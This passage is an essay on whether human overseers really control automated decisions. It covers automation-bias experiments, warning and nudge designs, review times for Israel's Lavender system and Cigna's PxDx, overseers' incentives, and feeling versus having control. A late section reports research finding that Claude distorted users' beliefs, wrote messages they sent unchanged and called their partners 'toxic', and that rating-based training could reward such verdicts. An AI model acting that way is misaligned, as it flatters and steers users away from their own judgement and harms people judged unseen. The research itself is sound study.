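Deferring to the system was reasonable given what the participants had been told about it. If the doctor who is right 75% of the time believes the system is right 96% of the time, she expects to disagree with it in 27 of 100 cases, and expects the system to be right in 24 of those. Deferring is then the better policy. But if the system's accuracy has dropped to 50%, they will disagree in about 50 cases, and she will be right in 37 or 38 of them. Deferring would now discard half of her correct answers. Judging first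 gives her an opinion of her own, but to know whose opinion to trust, she would need up-to-date information about how often the system is right. The participants had only an outdated figure.

### Do warnings help?

If out-of-date reassurance is part of the problem, a warning might correct it. Vicente and Matute tested this with 175 university students, who classified invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy by whether they had more dark or light cells, a task anyone could do without help. An AI system advised them on 60 samples and was wrong every time about one kind, those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. One group read beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure.

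When the advice was wrong, students who had read about the errors misclassified 13% of the samples, compared with 20% for those who had read about the correct recommendations and 29% for those given no figure. The groups did equally well on the other samples, so the warning did not make students reject good advice. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, although the abstract emphasises that mentioning errors works better than mentioning accuracy. The clear difference was between the students warned about errors and those given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the task, when the students given no figure had begun to follow the wrong advice more often.

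The uninformed students accepted many of the system's wrong recommendations, even though they had a good idea of how often it was wrong. When asked afterwards, they guessed 22% of the time on average, and the true figure was about 17%. Some of them also picked up the system's bias. After the researchers switched the system off, this group misclassified 19% of the samples it had been wrong about, but only 3% of equally difficult samples that it had classified correctly.

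In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced the bias that people picked up. In a third, everyone got the warning, but people who had the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it. For a task that people can easily do themselves, leaving out a biased AI apparently prevents more errors than adding a warning does.

Results from clinicians are less encouraging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even when they knew that the system was unreliable. The difference may lie in the task. A student who has read a warning can look at the cells again and see which colour is more common, whereas a doctor who is unsure about a shadow on a lung may look again and be just as unsure. The warning gives her equal reason to doubt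 every recommendation but doesn't help her identify the wrong ones.

### A traffic light for doubtful cases

A more useful warning would pick out the doubtful cases. After the 2023 mammogram experiment, Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output, teaching people how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Probabilities help only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and in the cleaner's case it was no less confident.

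Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), the team behind the trial in Pakistan, took their warnings from other AI models instead. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also received a "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose.

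The nudge began with a general message, like the students' warning, that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test so that doctors would not expect it to be perfect. Then, for each case, the screen showed an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light based on the average of three language models from different families. The light was meant to draw doctors' attention to the recommendations that needed it.

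Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. The nudge had two parts, which doctors received together, so the result doesn't show which part helped.

It is still the most promising of these remedies, but it was more than a nudge, because it gave the doctors a second opinion from three more models, which the other group did not have. That opinion is useful only if those models don't make the same mistake. They can probably detect errors that researchers inserted on purpose more easily than errors that several models share because they learned from similar text. If all the models shared a mistake, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, and she might well check it less carefully than if there were no light.

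The nudge's scores can't show whether doctors are exercising their own judgment. One doctor may see a red light, go back to the patient's history and find that the diagnosis doesn't fit, while another rejects the diagnosis just because the light is red. Both may get the case right, but the second is still deferring to machines, now three others instead of the original one.

### When does a person improve the result?

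Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the system together should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first standard when the system was good, because they overrode too many right recommendations. When the system was bad, they met the first standard by correcting some of its errors, but failed the second because they would have done better without it. A patient might care more about the second standard, especially if the hospital had assured her that a doctor would check everything.

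In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. They tended to gain from the combination when they were better at the task than the AI, and to lose from it when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while results looked more favourable for tasks that involved creating something. Vicente and Matute note that the analysis also found that explanations made no significant difference to joint performance.

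The experiments it pooled mostly predate the language models that doctors now use. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with such models, which found possible benefits that varied by task, but the findings were very uncertain. Comparing the tasks where people working with AI succeed with those where they fail may therefore be more informative than averaging across all tasks.

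Some of the best results come from tasks where the system marks something that a person can then inspect. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two people. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, with 44% less reading work and no more false alarms. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, a system that marked possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. These trials measured how well doctors and AI performed together, so they don't show how often the doctors caught the AI's mistakes. A mammogram reader could miss more of the cancers that the AI missed even if the two together found more cancers overall.

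Open-ended diagnosis has gone less well. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, not significantly different from the 74% scored by doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A newer model would not necessarily have helped these doctors more, because they were already failing to use most of what GPT-4 offered. When a screen marks a growth, a doctor can often see at once whether it is there. But to check a proposed diagnosis, she may have to do most of the reasoning needed to reach it, and if she could do that reliably, she would need the advice less.

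Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers of 1,469 consultations at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of them. Of those recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes. The system also fully removed an existing risk in 118 consultations. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious harm that its investigators attributed to the system. Although the clinicians were poor at filtering out harmful advice, their patients were apparently no worse off on the outcomes the trial measured.

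These results are mildly encouraging for the cleaner, because the evidence that would save her payment is specific and quick to check, and a caseworker who looked at it would probably notice the mistake. But overseers had easier conditions in most of the experiments than they are likely to have in an office. Participants could replay a heartbeat as often as they liked or spend 12 minutes on a single case, and they didn't risk disappointing a manager by disagreeing with the system. In an editorial on the study of 457 clinicians, which AuntMinnieEurope quotes, Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that errors from automation bias are "likely to be further compounded by the usual time pressures" of clinical work.

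## Do overseers have the time and authority to refuse?

In most of those experiments, participants worked without time pressure. In an office, the employer decides how many cases an overseer must finish, and one can calculate whether she has time to check them.

Suppose the caseworker in the benefits office has to get through 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her two minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, including searching the archive and perhaps making a phone call, she can check 48 cases, or 20%, and only if she spends no time on the other 192. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 24 errors a day. By picking her 48 cases at random, she will come across about five of those errors and approve the other 19 without checking them. Checking every case would take 40 hours of work each day, or five full-time caseworkers, and an office that bought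 the software to reduce staffing may not want to hire them.

She would do better to choose which cases to open. If she glanced at every screen for 30 seconds, that would take two hours and leave six hours for 36 proper checks, which is more than the number of errors. In principle she could catch them all if the screen showed some sign of which cases were wrong, but the cleaner's screen shows none.

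Overseers need enough time to examine the evidence. A quick review isn't always careless, since some evidence, like a mark on a colonoscopy screen, takes only a moment to check. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Published figures show how tight these schedules are at two organisations.

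### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence source told him that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male (reproduced in Longreads, 2024).

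According to the sources summarised in Meyer (2024), *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how closely their phone records, social media connections and other data resembled those of known militants. At one point its list reportedly held 37,000 people. According to Ynetnews, the sources said the intelligence unit had checked a random sample and concluded that Lavender was right 90% of the time.

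If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would remove only the women among them. Twenty seconds may be plenty of time for that check, but it does little to establish whether a man is a militant.

The 20-second figure comes from one unnamed person's account of their own routine, and nobody timed the reviews. In a follow-up later that month, however, +972 Magazine attributed it to "intelligence officers" in the plural. The Guardian published a similar report, but The Conversation points out that it drew on the same six sources, so it doesn't confirm the figure independently. Meyer, writing for Fortune, could not verify the sources' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the military's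 systems.

A later Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, found a wider range of review times. Based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, it reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender, or from a related system called the Gospel, took between three minutes and five hours. Two people said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues had sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. The Post's account supports the claim that some reviews were empty, but not that 20 seconds was typical. Most of the sources in both investigations are anonymous, so the two may have some sources in common.

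The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected much of this in its reply to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army might attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. The IDF later told the Post that its tools had made a "human-led process" more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

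The first denial is hard to reconcile with a presentation that a senior officer gave in February 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, though it could not document when or where the military used it. The rest of the IDF's reply is easier to reconcile with the sources' accounts, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the sources describe what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also finds the two accounts partly consistent. An army can require independent examination while its analysts skip it, and their control would then be nominal in the sense the critics mean.

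If the sources are right, the analysts were short of time partly because of their superiors' decisions. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the new system produced 100 a day. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, had written a book calling for AI to "blast open" the "human bottleneck". Anyone who sees human review as a bottleneck will want less of it. Officers also set the score above which a person could become a target, according to Human Rights Watch. A lower threshold makes the list longer, so each name gets less attention unless the number of analysts also grows. Whoever chose the threshold probably had more influence on who died than an analyst who approved names one by one.

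### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The other figure comes from a March 2023 report by the American news organisation ProPublica on the health insurer Cigna. Cigna's PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company covers for it. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the refusal. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the caseworker would finish her 240 cases in under five minutes.

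This figure is more reliable than the one from Gaza because it comes from company records rather than memory. But the 1.2 seconds is an average, and doctors probably didn't look at most of the files. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could approve a batch of 50 refusals in about ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster for routine procedures. It also said that no patient missed out on care, because the review took place after treatment. It is fair to call PxDx a simple tool rather than AI, and the case shows that overseers can stop checking even a simple system. The point about care is also true, but patients may still have to pay for the treatment they received.

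The 1.2 seconds are easier to defend when the policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, because nobody needs to read the patient's notes to find that out, but then nobody needs a doctor's signature either. The signature adds something only when the answer depends on the patient, and then the doctor has to read the file. Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 argued that they were entitled to an individual review. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether the reviews had been lawful.

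### What it costs to refuse

More time would not help an overseer who can't risk using it. The caseworker is allowed to reject any recommendation, but she also has to consider how doing so could affect her.

Suppose she looks at a "stop" recommendation and thinks it is probably wrong. Let *p* be the probability she gives to its being wrong. If she approves it and it was wrong, she can say that she followed the system, as anyone would have done. Call the cost of that mistake to her 1. If she rejects it and it was right, she was wrong alone, which costs her *k*. If she thinks only of herself, she rejects the recommendation when

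*p > k·(1−p)*, which is the same as *p > k/(1+k)*

If wrongly rejecting a recommendation is as bad for her as wrongly accepting one, *k* is 1 and she rejects any recommendation she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly rejecting one is four times as bad for her, she rejects only when she is more than 80% sure the recommendation is wrong. She will then stop the cleaner's allowance even if she is 70% sure the cleaner should keep it. This calculation leaves out the cleaner's rent. A conscientious caseworker would consider it, but an employer who wants her to correct mistakes shouldn't make that go against her own interests.

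The office requires her to explain rejections but not approvals, which leaves her even less time for checking. If an explanation takes 20 minutes, each rejection uses up the time for two proper checks, so every error she corrects makes her a little less likely to find the next.

Output targets can have the same effect, even if nobody mentions overrides. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said that superiors "were always pressuring us" for more targets. An analyst who removes a name from the list then has less to show for the day. An overseer may also have nobody to tell about a concern. Two former senior leaders told the Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded a culture in Unit 8200 in which even junior analysts could take their concerns straight to top commanders. Another former official said those commanders weren't told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm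 or a person. Without that information, they could have made little use of a warning about the algorithm.

Some regulators try to push in the opposite direction. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found several guidance documents warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. This gives employers a reason to want more overrides, but not better ones. A manager who expected caseworkers to reject 5% of recommendations would probably get 5%, and an overworked caseworker could fill her quota with whichever rejections were easiest to explain.

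### Call screeners who overruled the score

Green concludes from his review of the evidence that when people override algorithms, they usually make decisions worse. He acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records to give them a risk score for each report.

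For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) used this fault to study whether working overseers notice when a system goes wrong, which is normally hard to observe outside a laboratory. The call screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score it showed was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Getting approval must have taken some effort, so the result suggests that a modest obstacle doesn't stop people who have a good reason to disagree.

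Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed the staff. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated the families of Black children more often than those of white children, with a gap of 20%. The screeners reduced the gap to 9%. They said they assessed each family's situation as a whole and made allowances for what the tool couldn't take into account.

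Both results have limits. The faulty scores in the first study came from a miscalculation, and a screener with the family's records may notice that a score doesn't fit them. It would be harder to notice that a correctly calculated score was a bad prediction. The second study shows that the screeners treated the two groups more alike, but not that they made fewer mistakes. A smaller gap could come from skipping unnecessary investigations or from missing some children who needed help. Cheng and colleagues describe their own findings on accuracy as more mixed.

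### Judges and police officers

American judges have far more authority than call screeners do. In many places, a judge deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial sees a score that estimates the risk of releasing him. The judge can ignore it, and nobody counts how many cases she finishes. But Green cites studies from several parts of the country in which judges often overrode recommendations to release people, so more of them waited for trial in jail. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which widened the racial gap in detention after courts started using the scores.

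Judges see facts that the score leaves out, so not every override of this kind is a mistake, though their predictions are as hard to check as a parole board's. A judge may have a good reason to treat two people with equal scores differently in a single case, but a repeated pattern along racial lines is much harder to defend. These judges exercised real control by almost any definition, and some defendants would have been better off if the judges had had less of it.

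Risk scores may influence even judges who feel free to disagree with them. Green reports experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public who saw risk scores in made-up cases gave risk more weight relative to other sentencing considerations. A judge might think she had considered the score and set it aside, but still see the defendant mainly as a risk.

Courts have found it hard to say how much a risk score may influence a sentence. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a score may not be the "determinative factor" and required a written list of concerns about the tool to accompany each score. It upheld the sentence in the case before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is pointless if it may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, because improving sentences means changing some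 of them.

Police officers in London made the opposite mistake from the judges. They relied too much on a live facial recognition system, which compares the faces of passers-by with photographs on a watchlist, although nothing obliged them to follow its advice. Green cites research by Fussey and Murray, who found that the officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong, the first known arrest of its kind in the United States.

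### What separated success from failure?

Independent information is most useful if the overseer has it before she acts. The call screeners had information that the score did not include, because they had the report itself and could ask the caller what she had seen. A London officer who checked a match was repeating the software's comparison of two faces, and usually got independent evidence only by stopping the person and asking who he was. This would expose a mistaken match, but only after the police had stopped an innocent man.

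This fits the laboratory finding that people are better at rejecting errors they can inspect. It also partly answers Green's question, in Hindi's article, of why people who are not very good at making statistical predictions should be good at evaluating them. Perhaps they aren't, but a call screener who sees that a score doesn't fit the family's records is checking a fact and doesn't have to predict better than the tool. The caseworker would also be checking a fact if she opened the cleaner's payslips.

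But independent information isn't enough. Judges have plenty of it and can see the defendant in person, and the Detroit police could have compared the photograph with the man. Judges may also get the blame when a defendant they released commits a crime, but rarely when they jail a harmless one. This imbalance probably doesn't fully explain their severity, because call screeners face a similar one. They may be blamed if a child is harmed after they close a case, but they still reduced the racial gap.

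These comparisons don't show which factor mattered most, because the studies cover different jobs and define success differently, and none of them changed one condition while keeping the rest the same. They do show that giving people discretion or taking it away doesn't have a predictable effect by itself. Discretion made the treatment of Black and white families more equal in Allegheny County, but it made the treatment of defendants less equal in the courts.

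### Designing the overseer's job

If time, information and incentives all matter, an employer has to design the whole job as well as the screen. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* investigated what such a job would need by giving 12 experienced graders, in four groups, only 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 exam answers in psychology or programming. That is less than 15 seconds per answer, which is far too little for the task and less than the analyst in Gaza would have had.

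Most of the graders began by marking everything again themselves, which could not work. They did this because they were used to grading and the answers looked like a pile of exams, and some felt they owed it to the students. Several became frustrated or bored, and some felt useless. Some were willing to finish the work in their free time, which in a real office would hide the shortage of time from the manager who caused it.

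Once the graders accepted that they couldn't check everything, they chose what to check. Some picked answers with no marks or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worst. One grader looked for students who were about to fail because of the AI's mistakes, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group did. Another took marks away from students who had too many, and felt bad about it. Some also talked about checking whatever was easiest or most fun. An employer who tells overseers only to "review the results" leaves all of this to chance, including whether anyone looks for the mistakes that hurt people most.

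The study interprets these reactions using SMART, a model from the psychology of work in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. The graders had plenty of autonomy, since they could check the answers however they liked. But because they didn't know which decisions were theirs or who would answer for mistakes, that autonomy made them feel less in control.

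When the groups designed their own screens, they added ways to sort the answers and to see how confident the AI was. Two groups also removed the button for accepting each answer, because it tempted them to mark everything again. One group wanted to separate finding errors from correcting them. These are sensible ways to save attention, but without an accept button, every answer that nobody opens keeps the AI's mark, so the graders have moved from being in the loop to being on it. In the benefits office, the same change would let the system stop payments that no caseworker had seen, though the office would at least have to admit that its caseworker wasn't reviewing them all.

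Other ideas might make overseers happier without helping the people affected by their decisions. Some participants wanted a friendly AI colleague to discuss cases and share responsibility with, although this could increase bias, according to the study. One group added a "Board of Shame" where graders could post funny or strange answers, and one member said it would be extremely motivating. A student whose answer is posted there benefits from the graders' better mood only if it leads them to catch mistakes in her grade, and the workshops did not measure whether graders caught more mistakes.

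## Can people feel in control when they are not?

The exam graders could check the answers however they liked, yet they felt less in control because they didn't know which decisions were theirs. Conversely, a caseworker with a fast screen and an undo button may feel fully in charge of decisions that would have been the same without her.

### Measuring control and the feeling of control

We can test whether someone controls an outcome by changing what she does, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Where chance plays a part, her control is the probability of the outcome if she acts minus its probability if she doesn't. Just watching her can be misleading. If impatient passengers tend to press a lift's "close" button just before the doors close anyway, the button will seem to work even if it isn't connected.

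Researchers measure the sense of agency separately, most simply by asking people how much they felt they caused something. A less direct measure is intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when a similar movement is involuntary.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures on 13 people with no particular flying expertise, who supervised a simulated aircraft. When another plane appeared on its path, the aircraft needed a new heading. In one version the participant chose the heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. In other versions the autopilot chose the heading, or chose and set it, or did everything while the participant watched. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had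 worked, and participants estimated the delay.

The more the autopilot did, the longer the delay seemed and the less people felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. Estimated delay and the feeling of having caused the manoeuvre correlated strongly within each person (−0.84 on average), although each correlation was based on only four levels of automation. At the shortest delay, automation made no significant difference to people's estimates of its length.

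The caseworker's job is most like the version in which participants only pressed the button. The new heading took effect only when they pressed it, but they felt less responsible for the manoeuvre than when they had also chosen the heading. So people don't necessarily feel in control just because they make the final click.

Binding is a limited measure. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, interprets the weaker binding as a weaker perception of the causal link between an action and its effect, which is narrower than a feeling of being in charge. The fully automatic version had no button press, so participants timed the delay from a light and a sound, and the missing action may explain part of the difference. Binding also works over seconds, while the cleaner may lose her home weeks after the caseworker's click. Above all, binding measures how people experience an event and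 can't show what would have happened if they had acted differently.

In the flight task, participants' feeling of control matched their actual control because the researchers changed how much the participants did. An experiment can show that this feeling is misleading only if it changes how things look without changing the person's actual control.

### Does choosing a lottery ticket fool people?

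Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied this in games of chance. She defined the illusion as expecting a higher chance of success than the facts warrant, and predicted that features of games of skill, such as choice and competition, would produce it. In one experiment, people bought a lottery ticket at work and either chose it or took the one they were handed. When asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted nearly four and a half times as much as those who had not, according to *Deployment of Personal Luck*. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another experiment, in which some people were involved with their ticket over several days and others only on the day they bought it. When offered a swap for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds, 64% of those involved over several days kept their own, compared with 32% of the others.

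People might refuse to sell a lottery ticket for reasons other than a feeling of control. Some of the tickets showed football players, so a buyer may have liked the one he picked, or feared the regret of selling it and seeing it win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2020) expected to confirm the effect of choice, but changed their minds after the 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, reported in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* In the first seven, people who chose their own lottery numbers or colours were no more confident of winning than people who got theirs at random.

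Their tenth experiment compared real control with the appearance of it. Each participant got 50 cents and could bet any of it on one of six numbers. A win tripled the stake. For half the participants, every number had a 35% chance of winning, so choosing made no difference to the odds. They bet 18 cents on average, whether or not they had chosen their number. For the other half, the chances ranged from 10% for number one to 60% for number six. A random number won 35% of the time on average, but people who could choose could raise their chance to 60% by picking number six. They bet 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for people with assigned numbers.

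In some later experiments, choosers rated their chances slightly higher. People who chose from three identical boxes, one of which held a prize, gave their own box a 35.6% chance, while people who were assigned a box said 32.1%. But when the researchers asked people before they had a box, between a quarter and a third already thought some boxes were luckier than others. Anyone who believes a box is lucky will take it if allowed to choose, so choosers will look more confident even if choosing doesn't change what they believe.

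This is good evidence that choice alone doesn't make most people feel in control, but weaker evidence about other parts of Langer's theory, such as involvement. It also comes from lotteries whose rules the experimenters explained, whereas people who use software often don't know what happens after they press a button.

### Sliders that do nothing

In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues borrowed Langer's title, *The Illusion of Control*, for a study of social media feeds. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, which would give them little reason to suspect that the settings were broken.

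The effect on satisfaction may be much smaller than it first seemed. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, 2025) reports a new test with 762 Americans. Each participant browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed a random selection, and some had no setting. The earlier study had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but in the new one, having a setting raised it by about 0.13 points.

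One reason is that only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Using it raised the estimated probability that they felt in control from 8% to 12%, so most people who used it still did not feel in control. But the working slider's estimated effect on feelings of control was, if anything, a little smaller, and the two estimates overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. A company could not have discovered that its slider was broken just by asking users whether they felt in control.

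Reading a stranger's tweets for a minute is a low-stakes test of a fake filter. Privacy settings matter more. Hsu and colleagues recount that Facebook let people restrict their data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with outside apps that their friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

### A forecast people can adjust a little

Other controls do work, but only within narrow limits. People often refuse to use an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In three studies for *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. They preferred a modifiable algorithm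 even when the researchers severely restricted the changes they could make.

A little arithmetic shows why such a small freedom can improve accuracy. If people can move a forecast by at most *d* points, then

*error after adjustment ≤ error before adjustment + d*

Suppose the algorithm misses by 20 points on average, a person working alone misses by 25, and *d* is 2. Even someone who always adjusts in the wrong direction will miss by no more than 22 on average, so she still does better than she would alone. But the same limit applies when her adjustments are right. If she knows that a forecast is 40 points too high, she can only reduce the error to 38.

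An employer could use this to win over reluctant staff. If the benefits office let its caseworker change any allowance by up to 5%, but not decide whether to stop it, she might well feel that the decisions were more her own. The cleaner would gain nothing, because a 5% change would not restore a stopped payment.

Still, a small adjustment can be all that a person needs. Someone who asks an AI assistant to write to her landlord may change only the word "demand" to "ask", because that was all she cared about. The phone camera's owner needs only one tap to focus on her friend instead of the bush. An adjustment is enough when its range includes the outcomes that the person has reason to want, which is true for the tenant but not for the caseworker with her 5%.

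### Choosing freely from someone else's list

A person can also lose control before she chooses. Suppose a woman's partner forgets her birthday, and she asks an AI assistant what to write to him. It offers an angry message, a cold one and one that ends the relationship. She thinks about all three and sends the cold one. Her choice matters, because either of the other messages would have led to a different evening. But the assistant did not offer a message asking whether he was all right, which she might have preferred.

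To detect this kind of influence, a researcher has to keep the woman and her values the same and change how the system selects or words the options. If she sends a cold message after one list and a kind one after another, the list strongly influenced her decision. That doesn't make every list manipulative, since a friend would also suggest some replies and forget others. She keeps more control if the assistant first asks what she wants from the conversation and she can ask for something different.

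Offering her more options might not help much. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most alternatives and weakest when they had only one. Ten messages might therefore make her feel freer than three did, even if all ten were unfriendly. The caseworker's two buttons, "approve" and "reject", also leave out the option she needs. Neither lets her record that the case is still open and keep paying the cleaner while she phones the employer.

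Feeds select options too, and people don't always favour the designs that help them most. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) found in *Am I in Control?* that small changes to the TikTok feed could support users' sense of agency. Participants liked splitting the feed into pages best, although this had subtler measured effects than the alternative design.

### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contained

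The birthday message is invented, but people do ask AI assistants for this sort of help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

In one study of AI assistant transcripts, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This is closer to a loss of autonomy than to a loss of control, since someone can be very effective at pursuing an aim she got from somebody else. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. That potential exists when an assistant confirms a user's delusion, or when a user lets it make her moral judgements or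 value-laden decisions.

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A smaller Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It also summarised groups of similar conversations.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer still. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind varied widely by subject, from about 8% for relationships and lifestyle to about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

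In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were attracted to. Claude wrote the messages for them, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and the users appeared to send them with little or no change. In another group, users asked for verdicts on their partners, and Claude called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". These partners are the people being decided about, and they may lose a relationship over a judgement they never see and can't answer.

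The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 5,600, a user had acted on Claude's advice in a way that seemed to conflict with her own values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about one in 2,100, users had adopted distorted beliefs, and most kept believing them. These users are probably the clearest real cases of people who feel in charge of their own minds when they are not, though the researchers did not ask anyone how in control they felt.

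These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human rater's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every "mild" case as "moderate" would pass, and the 8% figure depends on the boundary between those two levels. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. The counts of actual harm, however, are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. Other assistants, with other users, could have quite different rates.

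In a second sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on satisfaction. The share of these conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not identify why. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and they usually rate an answer before they see its consequences. But companies use such ratings to train assistants, so an assistant could learn to give the verdicts and scripts that people like at the time.

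### When handing over a decision is an exercise of agency

Another explanation for the high ratings, according to Sharma and colleagues, is that people may have a robust desire to defer. That desire need not be a weakness. Klusowski and colleagues ran experiments with chocolates as well as lotteries. In one, some participants could either pick one of four identical-looking chocolates or have one picked for them, and 69% let someone else pick. They lost nothing by deferring, because they had no reason to prefer one chocolate to another.

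Delegation can also let people do more of what they care about. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who wants to protect a forest from developers but has no time to write to the authorities, so she asks an AI to draft a public comment. If the comment reflects her views, she has taken part in a decision she would otherwise have missed. If it misstates them, the action no longer fits her values, even though she still chose to delegate it. The researchers therefore don't treat deference as disempowering in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and people who rely on satellite navigation lose nothing important by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

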